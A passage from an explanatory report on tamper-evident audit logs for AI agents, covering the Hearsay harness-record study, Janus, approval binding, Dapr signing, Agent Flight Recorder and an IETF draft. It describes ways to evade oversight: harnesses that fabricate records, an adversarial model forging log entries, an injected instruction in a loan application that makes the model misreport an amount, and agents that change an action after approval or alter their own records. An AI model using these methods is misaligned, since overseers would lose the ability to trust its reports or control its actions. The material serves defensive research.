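The readers' estimates of how much evidence was corroborated were 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An investigator who asked Gemini for a report would read that nearly all of its evidence was corroborated, when more than half was not.

The last column was bound to be low, because only two files came from outside the harness. Readers took 49 to 70% of their quotations from those two files when they named the fault, but only 2 to 9% when they reconstructed the agent's steps. Someone could therefore prove what was wrong with the code, but had to trust the harness's records for almost all of the agent's steps. In a typical run, readers also recovered only 33 to 40% of the agent's relevant actions, although they rarely invented any.

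The figures for naming the fault may be too high. Three models graded the answers, and an answer counted as correct if two of them accepted it. The strictest grader alone would have given Gemini 49% and DeepSeek 59%. Human graders accepted 12 of 25 answers based on the record and the two files, while the model graders accepted 18. Five people also read one run of each task and tried to name the fault themselves, and their majority answer was correct for 11 of the 14 runs.

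### Readers looking for alterations

To test whether readers could notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and used a script to omit, rewrite or fabricate one entry in each copy. They kept improving the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the clean and altered copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The readers had a harder task because they saw only one copy at a time.

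The human panel had twenty members. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Fabrications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
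| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. Some of those false alarms came from the experiment's setup. The researchers had replaced repeated passages in some records with placeholders to save space, and Gemini flagged 18 of 20 clean SWE-agent records, which contained many placeholders. Claude and the human panel raised fewer false alarms, but both missed more than half of the alterations.

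Omissions were especially hard for DeepSeek, which flagged 22% of the records with a missing entry and 20% of clean ones. A missing step can look the same as one that never happened, a problem that Nian and colleagues left open. Stronger models than these three now exist and might catch more rewrites and fabrications. But if an omission leaves the rest of the record consistent, even a stronger model would have no evidence of it in the record.

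### A harness that lied in 28 runs

In those tests the alterations came after the run, so a hash chain or a copy stored elsewhere could have exposed them. Dai and colleagues also tested a harness that falsified the record while the agent was working. They modified aider to omit the model's first reply from the record in 14 runs. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, in which the agent claimed to have rerun the whole test suite with every test passing.

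The harness also kept a hash chain over its record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs. This was guaranteed because the harness computed each digest from whatever it had just written.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in these runs, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it identified the invented claim every time, apparently because the record contained no output from the supposed test run. But it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful. It objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, a rate not much higher than for honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of 14 honest records and only 8 of the 14 with a missing reply.

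### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's record

The unmodified version of SWE-agent left some tool calls out of its records. In November, the researchers ran it 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared its records with an independent log of the model's traffic. The model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from SWE-agent's records.

SWE-agent had rejected most of the missing calls. It rejected 21 because the model had requested several at once, and SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. It discarded these calls and prompted the model to try again. It rejected another 14 because they included a time limit, an option it does not support. The remaining two are unexplained. For both kinds of rejection, the error message went into the model's next prompt but not into the record, so the model's history contained a failed attempt that an investigator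 could not see.

There is no sign of intent here, and a rejected request to edit a file is usually harmless. But the same gap could hide a serious attempt, such as the blocked first message in Nian and colleagues' email example.

The number of SWE-agent records with misleading gaps or labels varied by model, with 4 of 28 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 of 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one of the Claude runs, SWE-agent saved its own timeout message in the assistant role, so a reader would think the model had written it. In a count of 395 unaltered records, only two from other harnesses had comparable gaps, both from aider.

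Missing calls also matter for research, because many studies rely on saved records like these. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), for instance, compares the records of three coding agents to explain why they succeed or fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should study logs because pass-or-fail scores can conceal dangerous actions, but this works only if the logs include those actions.

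### A second writer at two boundaries

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose is a second writer, a program outside the harness that keeps its own account of the run. PeerReview gave each party in a network a log for a similar reason. The second writer watches two places:

- Between the harness and the model, all traffic passes through a proxy, a relay that copies each message before forwarding it. The proxy sees what the model wrote, which tools it requested and which tool results the harness sent back.
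- Between the harness and its environment, the sandbox in which the agent runs logs every process that starts, whether it ended in an error, and every file that changes.

Both accounts go into an append-only, hash-chained log, and a public timestamping service dates the log's latest digest. The second writer also copies the harness's record as it grows, which exposes any later edit to that record. The second writer only observes the run, whereas some other recorders can delay an action until they have logged it.

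An investigator can then search the record for each text that passed through the proxy, a check the researchers call the query. If a text is missing, the harness omitted it. The investigator can also search the log for each text in the record. If a text never passed through the proxy, it was fabricated or rewritten.

Suppose the refund shop's harness sends the model the order system's answer, "not eligible", but writes "eligible" in the record. It also adds a $40 promise that the model never made. The query reports that "not eligible" is missing from the record. The reverse check reports that neither "eligible" nor the promise ever passed between the harness and the model. (The tested version skips very short texts, under 20 characters, so the shop would need to lower that limit.)

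In the 28 runs with the lying harness, the query found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented paragraphs. The researchers got the same result when they confined the harness so that it could not bypass the proxy or write to the log in the second writer's name.

A harness could also give the model and the record the same false result, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. The researchers tested this by modifying mini-SWE-agent to report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. It did so in 11 runs, and the sandbox's log exposed all of them because it showed that the test program had ended with an error. None of the 14 unmodified runs raised an alarm. A sandbox log would not help the refund shop if its harness changed "not eligible" to "eligible" before calling the model, since the order system runs on another computer. The shop would also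 need a log from the order system.

### How well the comparison worked

The researchers wrote the comparison rules while studying the original records, so results on those records are weak evidence of how well the rules work on new ones. They ran two more tests on records from other models, again using a script to alter copies.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
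| Records from DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after new exemptions |
| Records from GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The false alarms in the first test show why the rules need adjusting for each harness. Of the 37 flagged records, 27 came from SWE-agent, which saves the result of the agent's final action without sending it to the model. The reverse check therefore treated these genuine entries as invented. The researchers exempted them and a few similar classes after seeing the records, so the final figure of 1 in 115 is weaker evidence than it looks.

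The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run of the GPT-5.5 test, so that objection doesn't apply to it. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported missing text in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but those records did lack tool calls.

To test whether the reverse check rarely raised an alarm because it was too lenient, the researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the log of a different task. The check flagged all 199.

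The researchers later added GPT-5.5 runs with cline and opencode under the same rules. The checks reported 52 of 56 alterations and flagged none of the 56 clean records. However, the scoring script, chosen in advance, could not read opencode's database properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. The other 5 appeared after the researchers corrected the decoding.

In a further test, DeepSeek V4 Pro acted as an adversary. It received the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the log, and tried to add a false entry to each of 100 records without being caught. All 65 attempts that contained new text failed. The other 35 used a small-scale form of replay, repeating something the model had really said earlier in the run, and all of them passed because the words were in the log. The researchers then changed the rule so that each passage in the log could account for only one entry by the model.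 On 50 new records, the revised rule caught all 19 attempts at reuse, even though the adversary knew about the change. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records in the DeepSeek set, where the original rule had flagged none.

Giving the readers the outside log changed their success rate at naming the fault by at most about two percentage points, but it raised the share of their quotations from outside the harness by 12 points for Claude and 5 for each of the others. An investigator with this log would therefore reach largely the same diagnosis, with somewhat more evidence that did not depend on the harness.

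### What the second writer cannot see

Because final tool results are exempt from the check, changes to them can go undetected. In one of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test, the script had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of the run. The harness never sends that output to the model, so the proxy has nothing to compare it with. Disputes are often about the last result, such as the payment service's confirmation that a refund went through. The sandbox's log of errors could provide a comparison for a test program's output, but not for a remote service's.

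Neither check covers user messages, so a harness could invent a request from the customer without being noticed. The log also shows only that the model wrote something, not whether it is true. If the agent falsely claims to have refunded $40, the claim appears in both the log and the record.

The design assumes an honest operator, which is its most serious limitation for outsiders. The operator runs both the harness and the second writer, and can empty the log's database or remove its protections. A shop could use a second writer to check whether its agent software keeps accurate records, but a customer in a dispute with the shop would still have to trust the shop. The timestamp helps only a little, because it shows that a digest existed at a certain time, not that the log was complete.

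The experiments were also narrow. Every run was a coding task of at most seven minutes, and the harnesses wrote their records in only five formats. Agents that work for days, compact their history or share a memory with other agents would produce records that are harder to compare. Aider was the only harness whose own false records, written during a run, were put through the two-way comparison. The other alterations were edits to copies of finished records, made to simulate a harness that had written false records.

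Overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The second writer is about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 for each record format, and the proxy adds roughly a millisecond to each model call. The log needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the record. The researchers' version took 2.78 times as much, mainly because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole record at every step and the second writer saved each new copy. Maintaining the rules may be more work, because any harness update can change the record format.

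### The model provider's own copies

A model provider receives everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the operator does not control the provider's computers. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copy of each call within 24 hours. All 708 copies matched the proxy's log exactly, and the checks produced the same findings with either source. The provider's copy is the only source in the study that an investigator who doubts the operator could use to detect a falsified outside log.

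Coverage was less complete for cline and opencode, which receive the model's answers as a stream. OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. The study didn't test copies from any other provider. Such copies can show only what the model received and wrote, not what a tool did.

The operator also decides whether a copy exists. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, a call can be retrieved later only if the request asked OpenAI to store it. OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* describes how to remove a stored call. Customers that OpenAI has approved for "Zero Data Retention" cannot store these calls, even if they ask to. By default, OpenAI also keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, usually for no more than 30 days.

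A customer who waited two months to complain about a refund might therefore find no copy at OpenAI. Its absence would prove little, since the shop could have had ordinary privacy reasons for not storing one. A surviving copy that contradicted the shop's record would be much stronger evidence. Such copies would be dependable only if the shop committed to storing them before any dispute arose and someone other than the shop collected them while they still existed.

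## Recorders that write down an action before it happens

The second writer in the Hearsay study watches an agent's traffic but does not delay it. If the refund shop's systems crashed just after a payment, the money could be gone before any log recorded it. Some newer designs place the recorder between the agent and its tools, so that an action cannot start until an entry for it is stored. The agent must also have no access to that storage, because agents that could write to their own records have altered them in tests.

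### A refund through Janus

Arslan calls the central rule of Janus "evidence before effect". Suppose the order system has answered "eligible" and the agent wants to refund $40:

1. The agent proposes the payment and states the amount and the order number.
2. A gate, which is a set of fixed rules, checks the proposal. The gate can read only what is in the log, including the order system's answer from the earlier step. The paying step cannot supply that answer itself.
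3. If the rules require a person's approval or a check by a separate program, Janus waits for the answer, stores it and has the gate decide again.
4. Janus stores the decision, along with the facts and the version of the rules behind it.
5. Janus stores an entry marking the payment as about to go out, and only then sends the request to the payment service.

If the gate refuses, the payment service never receives a request. Janus also holds irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded.

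Janus can enforce this order only for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. If developers use Janus's Python toolkit instead, the agent's own program carries out the action after Janus approves it. A program that ignored a refusal could still make the payment, and the log would contain the refusal but not the payment.

### Crashes and reversals

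If a crash comes before Janus has stored the decision, nothing has happened yet, and the task resumes from the last entry. If it comes after the release entry but before the payment, Janus finds the entry on restart and sends the request. A crash after the payment but before Janus has stored the result is harder to handle, because the log looks the same as if the payment had not been made. Janus sends the request again under the same identifier, so that the payment service can recognize a duplicate. However, Janus's MCP relay does not yet pass the identifier on, so the shop could still pay twice.

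An entry written before an action leaves it uncertain whether the action happened, but it gives an investigator something to check. If the log has an entry for a payment, the investigator can ask the payment service whether the payment went out. If the recorder writes entries only afterwards, a payment may go out without an entry, and the investigator may have no reason to ask about it.

Arslan tested this by killing the program at every transition in a set of scenarios, 225 times in all, and each task reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. Another test killed the log writer 81,033 times over 72 hours without damaging the log. However, entries can still be lost if the whole machine fails. When Arslan killed the main copy and switched to a backup, one of 40 entries that Janus had confirmed as stored was missing.

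If a later step fails, Janus undoes the earlier ones with a method from database research called a saga. Each reversible action has a matching action that cancels it, and Janus runs the cancelling actions in reverse order of dependency. In one test, five loan payments went through but the step that notifies the customer then failed, so Janus reversed all five payments. Both the payment and its reversal stay in the log, whereas restoring an old checkpoint can remove the payment from the history.

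### Checking the log without the operator

An auditor needs a copy of the log and one public key, and runs two programs. The first checks the signatures, the hash chain and the Merkle trees, and processed 100 million entries in 254.5 seconds on a laptop. The second replays the fixed rules without calling the model and reports any decision that the stored facts do not support.

Arslan tested Janus on 50 invented loan applications with a lending limit of €5,000. When the limit was in the model's instructions, the model approved no loans above it, so Janus had nothing to block. When the limit was only in Janus's rules, the model approved six loans above it. An otherwise identical agent without Janus paid out all six, while the agent with Janus paid out none. Arslan points out that a three-line check in the ordinary agent would also have stopped them. The advantage of Janus is that an outsider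 can confirm why each loan was refused. All 501 gate decisions across the three versions of the experiment passed verification.

### Approving one action and executing another

Human approval is only useful if the action the person approved is the action that runs. While designing the loan experiment, Arslan found that Janus itself did not guarantee this. It tied an approval to a particular attempt at a step, but the agent could change the amount while the question was open. A test produced this sequence:

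```
1   gate asks for approval     amount 100
2   approval arrives           "ok for 100"
3   gate passes the action     amount 1000000
4   step is ready to run       amount 1000000
```

Janus's own audit accepted the log because it checked each decision only against the facts stored with it, and each decision matched those facts. Janus now ties the approval to the exact proposal. The first version of this fix left five ways around it, which Arslan has since closed. An outside reviewer then found that an agent could answer a question meant for a person by signing with its own key and claiming the person's role. That gap is also closed. Although Janus was built for auditing, making this one approval step sound took several rounds of review.

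Similar failures have reached users. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three deployed agent products. In 12 of them the approval did not cover the action that ran, and in the other five the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

The approval request can also be misleading from the start, because in many coding agents the agent writes the description that the person reads. A hijacked agent can describe a harmless change of settings and run something else. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for a sound approval:

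- A trusted program outside the agent produces the description from the real action.
- The description includes everything that matters for security, such as where data will go.
- The agent cannot draw over the request or answer it.
- The approval is valid only for that exact action.

To meet the last condition, Weng's prototype compares a hash of the approved action with a hash of the action about to run, so approval for a $40 refund to one card would not cover a $400 refund or a refund to another card. The prototype refused all three substitutions Weng tried. It doesn't implement the protected channel to the person or the first part of the design, which is to make sure the agent has no other way to act.

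The description is the harder part. The prototype let through, without any warning, 10% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary system commands. It also labelled 87% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, and people who see that many warnings will probably start approving commands out of habit. Trusting more commands would reduce the warnings but let more abuse through. This should be less of a problem for the refund agent, since an amount and a payee are much easier to display accurately than a system command.

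Even an exact match between the approved and executed request may not be enough. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) set up a project in which saving a change triggered an automatic script. In 9 of 20 runs, the approved command also saved a file that the approval had not covered. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes requests whose effect changes with the surrounding data. For example, a manager might approve a refund of "the latest order" just before the customer places another one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that actions that are each acceptable alone can together do something the user has forbidden. A full log contains the evidence for this, but a reviewer has to piece the sequence together to see it.

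### Workflow engines that resume from their history

Companies already use workflow engines, which store the result of every finished step so that a program can recover from a crash. After a crash, the engine runs the program again from the beginning but uses the stored results instead of repeating finished steps. The refund program would get "eligible" from the history without querying the order system again. If calls to the model are steps too, the engine also reuses the model's earlier reply, which avoids the rewording that led to duplicate actions in the ACRFence tests.

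One such engine is Dapr, an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). CNCF's *Dapr Agents v1.0 reaches stable release* (2026) announced a framework for running AI agents on Dapr. As with any agent that reloads its history, someone who can edit the store could insert a false "eligible", and the program would act on it after the next restart.

Version 1.18, which Dapr (2026) released in June, can detect such edits. After each step, Dapr adds the new events to a signed hash chain. According to *Workflow history signing*, Dapr checks the entire chain every time it loads the history. If an event has changed, Dapr stops the workflow and marks it as failed, but leaves the altered history in place for investigators. It also discards results for tasks that the workflow never started. When another application completes a task, it signs the result together with the workflow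 and task identifiers, so nobody can reuse a genuine result from one refund for another.

The feature is off by default, and Dapr still classes it as a preview. A workflow that began with signing off will not load with it on, or vice versa. The root certificate behind the signatures is valid for one year by default, and workflows signed under it fail if the operator replaces it with one that uses a new key.

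None of the listed checks compares the history with a newer copy kept elsewhere, so an intruder who replayed a complete older version of a workflow, including its signatures, would presumably pass them all.

### Tracing causes across agents

Janus checks whether each action had permission, whereas Bindschaedler and colleagues built Agent Flight Recorder mainly to help investigators work out how a long series of actions went wrong. Each entry has fields for the action the model proposed, the rules checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields cover the sources the agent had read, the software versions in use and the agent that delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid storing it.

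The delegation field contains the hash of an entry in the other agent's log. If the shop's agent asked a payment company's agent to send the $40, an investigator could follow the link from the payment to the request, and from there to the email that prompted it, even though each company holds its own log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated runs and compared searches of these fields with text searches of a plain log. A text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the structured field returned just that entry. The researchers chose both the failures and the searches and did not compare the recorder with commercial monitoring tools, so the advantage in a real investigation could be much smaller.

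They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often each level of protection detected the change.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

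The hash chain detected every change except those to the final entry, but only anchoring revealed a second version of the log. These results mostly confirm that the cryptography works as designed.

Agent Flight Recorder can let an action run before its entry is stored, and the agent keeps running if the blockchain used for anchoring is unavailable. Janus stores the entry first but cannot yet anchor its log. Janus would therefore be more useful than anchoring to an operator worried about crashes or a hijacked agent, but less useful to a customer who distrusts the operator.

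### Five requirements for an audit

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability, each of which an auditor needs to judge an agent's conduct soundly. They turn these into an Auditability Card that developers could publish with their systems. A sixth question covers what happens if the logs are missing. The table includes their sample answers for Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run.

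| Dimension | Question on the card | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls with their arguments, output, time and the decision on each |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation |
| Policy checkability | Which rules can a program check from the record? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored beside the call |
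| Responsibility attribution | How far back can an auditor trace responsibility? | To the immediate executor and session, and only partly beyond |
| Evidence integrity | What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| (none) | What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery |

The third question matters most when someone designs a log. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other details it contains. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, an auditor cannot determine from the record whether the agent complied.

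A scan intended to show that current systems fall short flagged 617 possible security flaws in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% of the total involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. These findings make poor auditability likely, but the scan did not measure auditability or identify gaps in the projects' records.

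A separate experiment tested whether an auditor could tell which agent wrote which text without logs. Each agent's text carried a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, and the auditor held the keys to the patterns. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent. After removing all agent identifiers, the researchers reported 21.5 to 24.5% attribution at the level of whole agents, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. These figures are hard to interpret because, by a simple count, guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time. The method has to be in place before the agents write, and it can show which agent wrote a passage but not which tools that agent used.

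Nian and colleagues developed the scanner, Aegis and the recovery method themselves, and they have not yet audited any system on all five dimensions. The card can be useful without such an audit, because developers use it only to disclose what their logs cover.

### What recording costs

| System | What the researchers timed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Janus | One step, from proposal to final record | 5.4 ms with one task at a time, 13.5 ms with eight, 66 ms with 256 |
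| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event | 0.048 ms, against 0.020 ms for a plain log |
| Aegis | Checking one tool call | 8.3 ms |

The times measure different work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. All are short compared with a model call, which Nian and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds. In the loan experiment, Janus added a median of 81 to 126 milliseconds per application, while the model took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. The figures for Janus in the table may be somewhat low because the virtual disk in those tests might have confirmed entries before storing them.

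Janus slows down under heavy load mainly because each decision has to wait for an up-to-date view of the log. Checking the rules takes at most 0.02 milliseconds. An organization running a few agents would hardly notice the delay, but at 256 simultaneous tasks Janus far exceeded its 25-millisecond target.

Agent Flight Recorder needs 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. Preparing an anchor takes about 30 milliseconds, but is done only once per batch and can run in the background. Posting a digest after every 10 events instead of every 100 raises the estimated cost of anchoring tenfold, to $23 per 100,000 events. At one event per second, it also limits what an intruder could still rewrite to the last 10 seconds of events, instead of the last 100.

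### What the recorders cannot see

A recorder in front of the tools misses any action that bypasses it. If the agent finds a stored password and contacts the payment service directly, neither Janus nor Agent Flight Recorder will record the payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off the recorder unnoticed, but they have not built such a system. A simpler check is to compare the log with the payment service's own list of payments.

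The gate also depends on what the agent declares. In the loan experiment, one applicant asked for €40,000 but hid an instruction in the application text to report €4,000. The model did so, and the gate applied every rule to the lower amount. The model declined that loan for another reason. When Arslan replaced the model's decisions with those of a program that approved everything, Janus paid loans whose declared amounts the applications did not support, four in one run and three in another. The log contained a valid decision for each of these loans.

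### The privacy cost of storing everything

A more detailed audit log accumulates more personal data. The refund log might hold names, addresses and complaints, and it is designed to be impossible to alter. A customer may later ask the shop to delete her data, as European data protection law often allows. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't offer a specific solution.

Agent Flight Recorder can keep the content of each entry in a separate encrypted store, so that the protected log holds only hashes and a few details such as the tool's name and the time. Each entry has its own key, so in a dispute over one refund, the shop could give the auditor the keys to the few entries about that refund and keep the rest private. But this depends on the auditor's cooperation, because all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key. A court that obtained the batch key could read every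 conversation in the batch.

The same design makes deletion awkward. Destroying an entry's key should make the content unreadable while leaving the hash chain intact, but anyone with the batch key can compute the entry's key again. The shop would have to destroy the batch key too, after re-encrypting any other customers' entries it still needed. Batch keys derive from a master secret, so an operator that kept the secret could presumably recreate them. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this method satisfies the law. Janus can also erase a person's data by destroying a key, but it cannot yet dispose of expired records.

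Deletion also has a drawback for the customer. Once the key is gone, an investigator can use the remaining hash to verify the customer's copy of the conversation, if she kept one, but cannot use it to find out what the agent promised her.

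## Verifiable Agent Conversation Records, a format proposed at the IETF

An auditor checking the logs of several agent products has to learn a different format for each. Dai and colleagues ran into this problem in the Hearsay study, where their script misread opencode's database. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common signed format. They published a first version through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in February 2026 and a second on 31 August.

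The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal without the status of a standard. Anyone can submit one, and it lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. The February version carries a notice that such drafts should not be cited except as "work in progress". That version expired two days before the second version appeared.

### Seven goals

Most harnesses save similar information, such as messages, tool calls and results, but they name and arrange it differently. In slides for an IETF meeting in March, Birkholz and colleagues describe existing agent logs as proprietary and specific to each vendor. Their draft has seven goals:

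1. Assure a reader that the recording matches the conversation that actually occurred.
2. Provide a general structure that fits most agent conversations and can be extended.
3. Use the IETF's existing work on attestation to give believable evidence of how the recording was made.
4. Use its existing work on transparency services to make records auditable afterwards and stop signers from disowning them.
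5. Help reviewers find unauthorized tool calls, reasoning that doesn't match the agent's actions, and agents that perform differently in tests and in real use.
6. Let vendors translate their own logs into a common form.
7. Produce records that help organizations show they comply with regulations.

A data format can do much to give records a common structure and make them easier to translate. Vendors can also keep details that the format doesn't cover, because it accepts extra fields almost everywhere. But if two vendors each add their own field for a manager's approval of a refund, an auditor's program has to know both field names, even if both records follow the format.

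For the compliance goal, Birkholz and colleagues compared 11 laws, standards and certification schemes and derived 11 categories of requirements. Some of their general claims go further than their evidence. For example, they write that all the frameworks require some protection against unauthorized changes to logs, but they list supporting text from only four, and one of those passages is about software component lists and vulnerability reports.

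### The refund as a record

Each entry in the format has one of six types: user, assistant, tool call, tool result, reasoning or system event. A system event marks something that happened to the session itself, such as its completion. Here is a simplified record of the refund conversation:

```
{
  "version": "3.0.0-draft",
  "id": "record-81",
  "created": "2026-12-01T10:05:00Z",
  "recording-agent": { "name": "shop-harness" },
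  "session": {
    "session-id": "refund-17",
    "entries": [
      { "type": "user",
        "content": "customer asks for a $40 refund" },
      { "type": "tool-call", "call-id": "c1",
        "name": "look_up_order", "input": { "order": 5512 } },
      { "type": "tool-result", "call-id": "c1",
        "output": "not eligible" },
      { "type": "assistant",
        "content": "refund refused" }
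    ]
  }
}
```

The shared "call-id" lets an auditor match the answer "not eligible" to this particular lookup. That helps when an agent makes several calls at once, but the field is optional for tool calls. Entries can also point to a parent entry, so an auditor can reconstruct a conversation that branched.

Birkholz and colleagues place both user and system input under the "user" type, so the record has no separate type for the shop's standing instructions. This could hide an important difference, since models rank the shop's instructions above a customer's message. When the draft came up at an IETF meeting in July, one participant asked whether records should include system prompts and the list of available tools.

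The format only requires reasoning entries to include whatever reasoning is available. A reviewer checking whether an agent's reasoning matches its actions may therefore have only the provider's summary of that reasoning, or nothing at all.

The February version of the draft described numeric timestamps as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. A program that read a timestamp in seconds as milliseconds would date this refund to January 1970. The August version says milliseconds in both places.

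### The signed envelope

The record goes inside an envelope based on COSE, an existing IETF standard for signing compact data. The envelope has four parts:

```
protected header      signing details, covered by the signature
unprotected header    information about the record, not covered
payload               the record itself, covered by the signature
signature             made with the signer's private key
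```

*Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides from July 2026, puts the record's metadata in the unprotected header, which lets someone sort or search records without opening them. In the February version, that metadata includes a hash of the content. The signature doesn't cover this header, so someone could change the hash or other metadata without invalidating the signature. An auditor should check the signature against the payload and use the metadata only to sort or search records.

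The auditor also needs the exact bytes that the shop signed. Saving the record with different spacing would make the signature fail, even if every word stayed the same. The draft's introduction is confusing because it says that signing of JSON records "is done via" the standard that defines JSON, but that standard has no signing method. Judging by the envelope, Birkholz and colleagues probably mean a COSE signature over the JSON text.

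### From registration to an auditor's check

A signature alone doesn't stop the shop from rewriting the record and signing it again. To guard against this, the draft relies on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF project that extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) sets out SCITT's design, which is meant to be general because existing transparency systems served specific uses, such as website certificates.

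SCITT has three main roles. An issuer signs a statement, a transparency service registers it in an append-only log, and a relying party later checks it. In the refund case the shop is the issuer and an auditor is the relying party:

1. The harness converts its log into the record above and signs it with the shop's private key.
2. The shop sends the signed record to the transparency service.
3. The service checks the signature and its own rules on who may register what. It then adds the record to its log and returns a receipt, which contains a Merkle inclusion proof and the service's signature on the log's root.
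4. Two months later the customer complains, and the shop gives the auditor the signed record and the receipt.
5. The auditor checks the shop's signature, computes the digest of the signed record, combines it with the digests in the receipt to get the root, and checks the service's signature on that root.

If the shop changed "not eligible" to "eligible" before handing over the record, it could sign the new version, and the first check in step 5 would succeed. But the new version would have a different digest, so the root computed from it would not match the root that the service signed. The auditor could detect the change without trusting the shop or contacting the order system.

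The receipt shows that this record is in the log, but not that it is the only record of the conversation. The shop could register one version that says "eligible" and another that says "not eligible", and later produce whichever helps. An auditor could find the second version by searching the log for the session identifier, if the service allowed such searches. The shop could also leave an embarrassing conversation unregistered, or wait until the customer complained and then register a record written to support its side. A rule that the shop must register every conversation within an hour, under consecutive numbers, would make both harder to hide. The service could also show different logs to different people, as a Certificate Transparency log can.

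The shop would probably not want an outside service to read its customers' messages. It could instead sign and register a digest of the record, keep the full record, and give it to the auditor only in a dispute. The service could still check the shop's signature, and the auditor could check the record against the digest. If the shop later deleted the conversation at the customer's request, the service would have no copy of the text to delete.

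SCITT is much further along than the agent format. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a list of the project's documents, shows that in spring 2026 its authors were giving the architecture a final check before publication as a proposed standard. The interface software would use to contact a transparency service was still a draft. The August version of the agent format still cites the architecture as a draft.

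### A signed record of something that didn't happen

The draft's first goal is to assure a reader that the recording matches the conversation that "actually occurred". A signature and a receipt can't do this alone. If the harness writes a false "eligible" in the record and then signs and registers it, every check in step 5 will succeed, just as the altered aider's hash chain passed verification in the Hearsay study. The auditor will have strong evidence only that the shop registered this false record and has not changed it since.

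When a harness converts its existing log into the new format, any gaps in that log carry over. The tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records, for instance, would also be missing from the signed versions. A program that checks the format can only confirm that the entries present have the right fields, so it cannot verify Birkholz and colleagues' claim that the list of entries captures all events automatically.

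The project's presentations have become more careful about this. The March slides promised "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". By July, *Verifiable Agent Conversations* described the format as "Detection, not prevention" and stated that a signature proves who signed, but not that the contents are true. The August draft still keeps the first goal in its original wording.

Signatures from other parties, as in PeerReview, would bring the format closer to that goal. The order system could sign its answer, and the harness could store the signature in an extra field of the tool result. The signature would also have to cover the call identifier and session, or the harness could reuse a genuine "eligible" answer from another refund.

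This would work best between two organizations. If a payment company's agent handled the shop's refunds, each company could sign its part of the exchange and keep the other's signature. Neither could later rewrite the payment request alone. When the shop runs both the agent and the order system, both signatures come from the shop, so they give much less assurance to an auditor who distrusts it.

### What attestation would add

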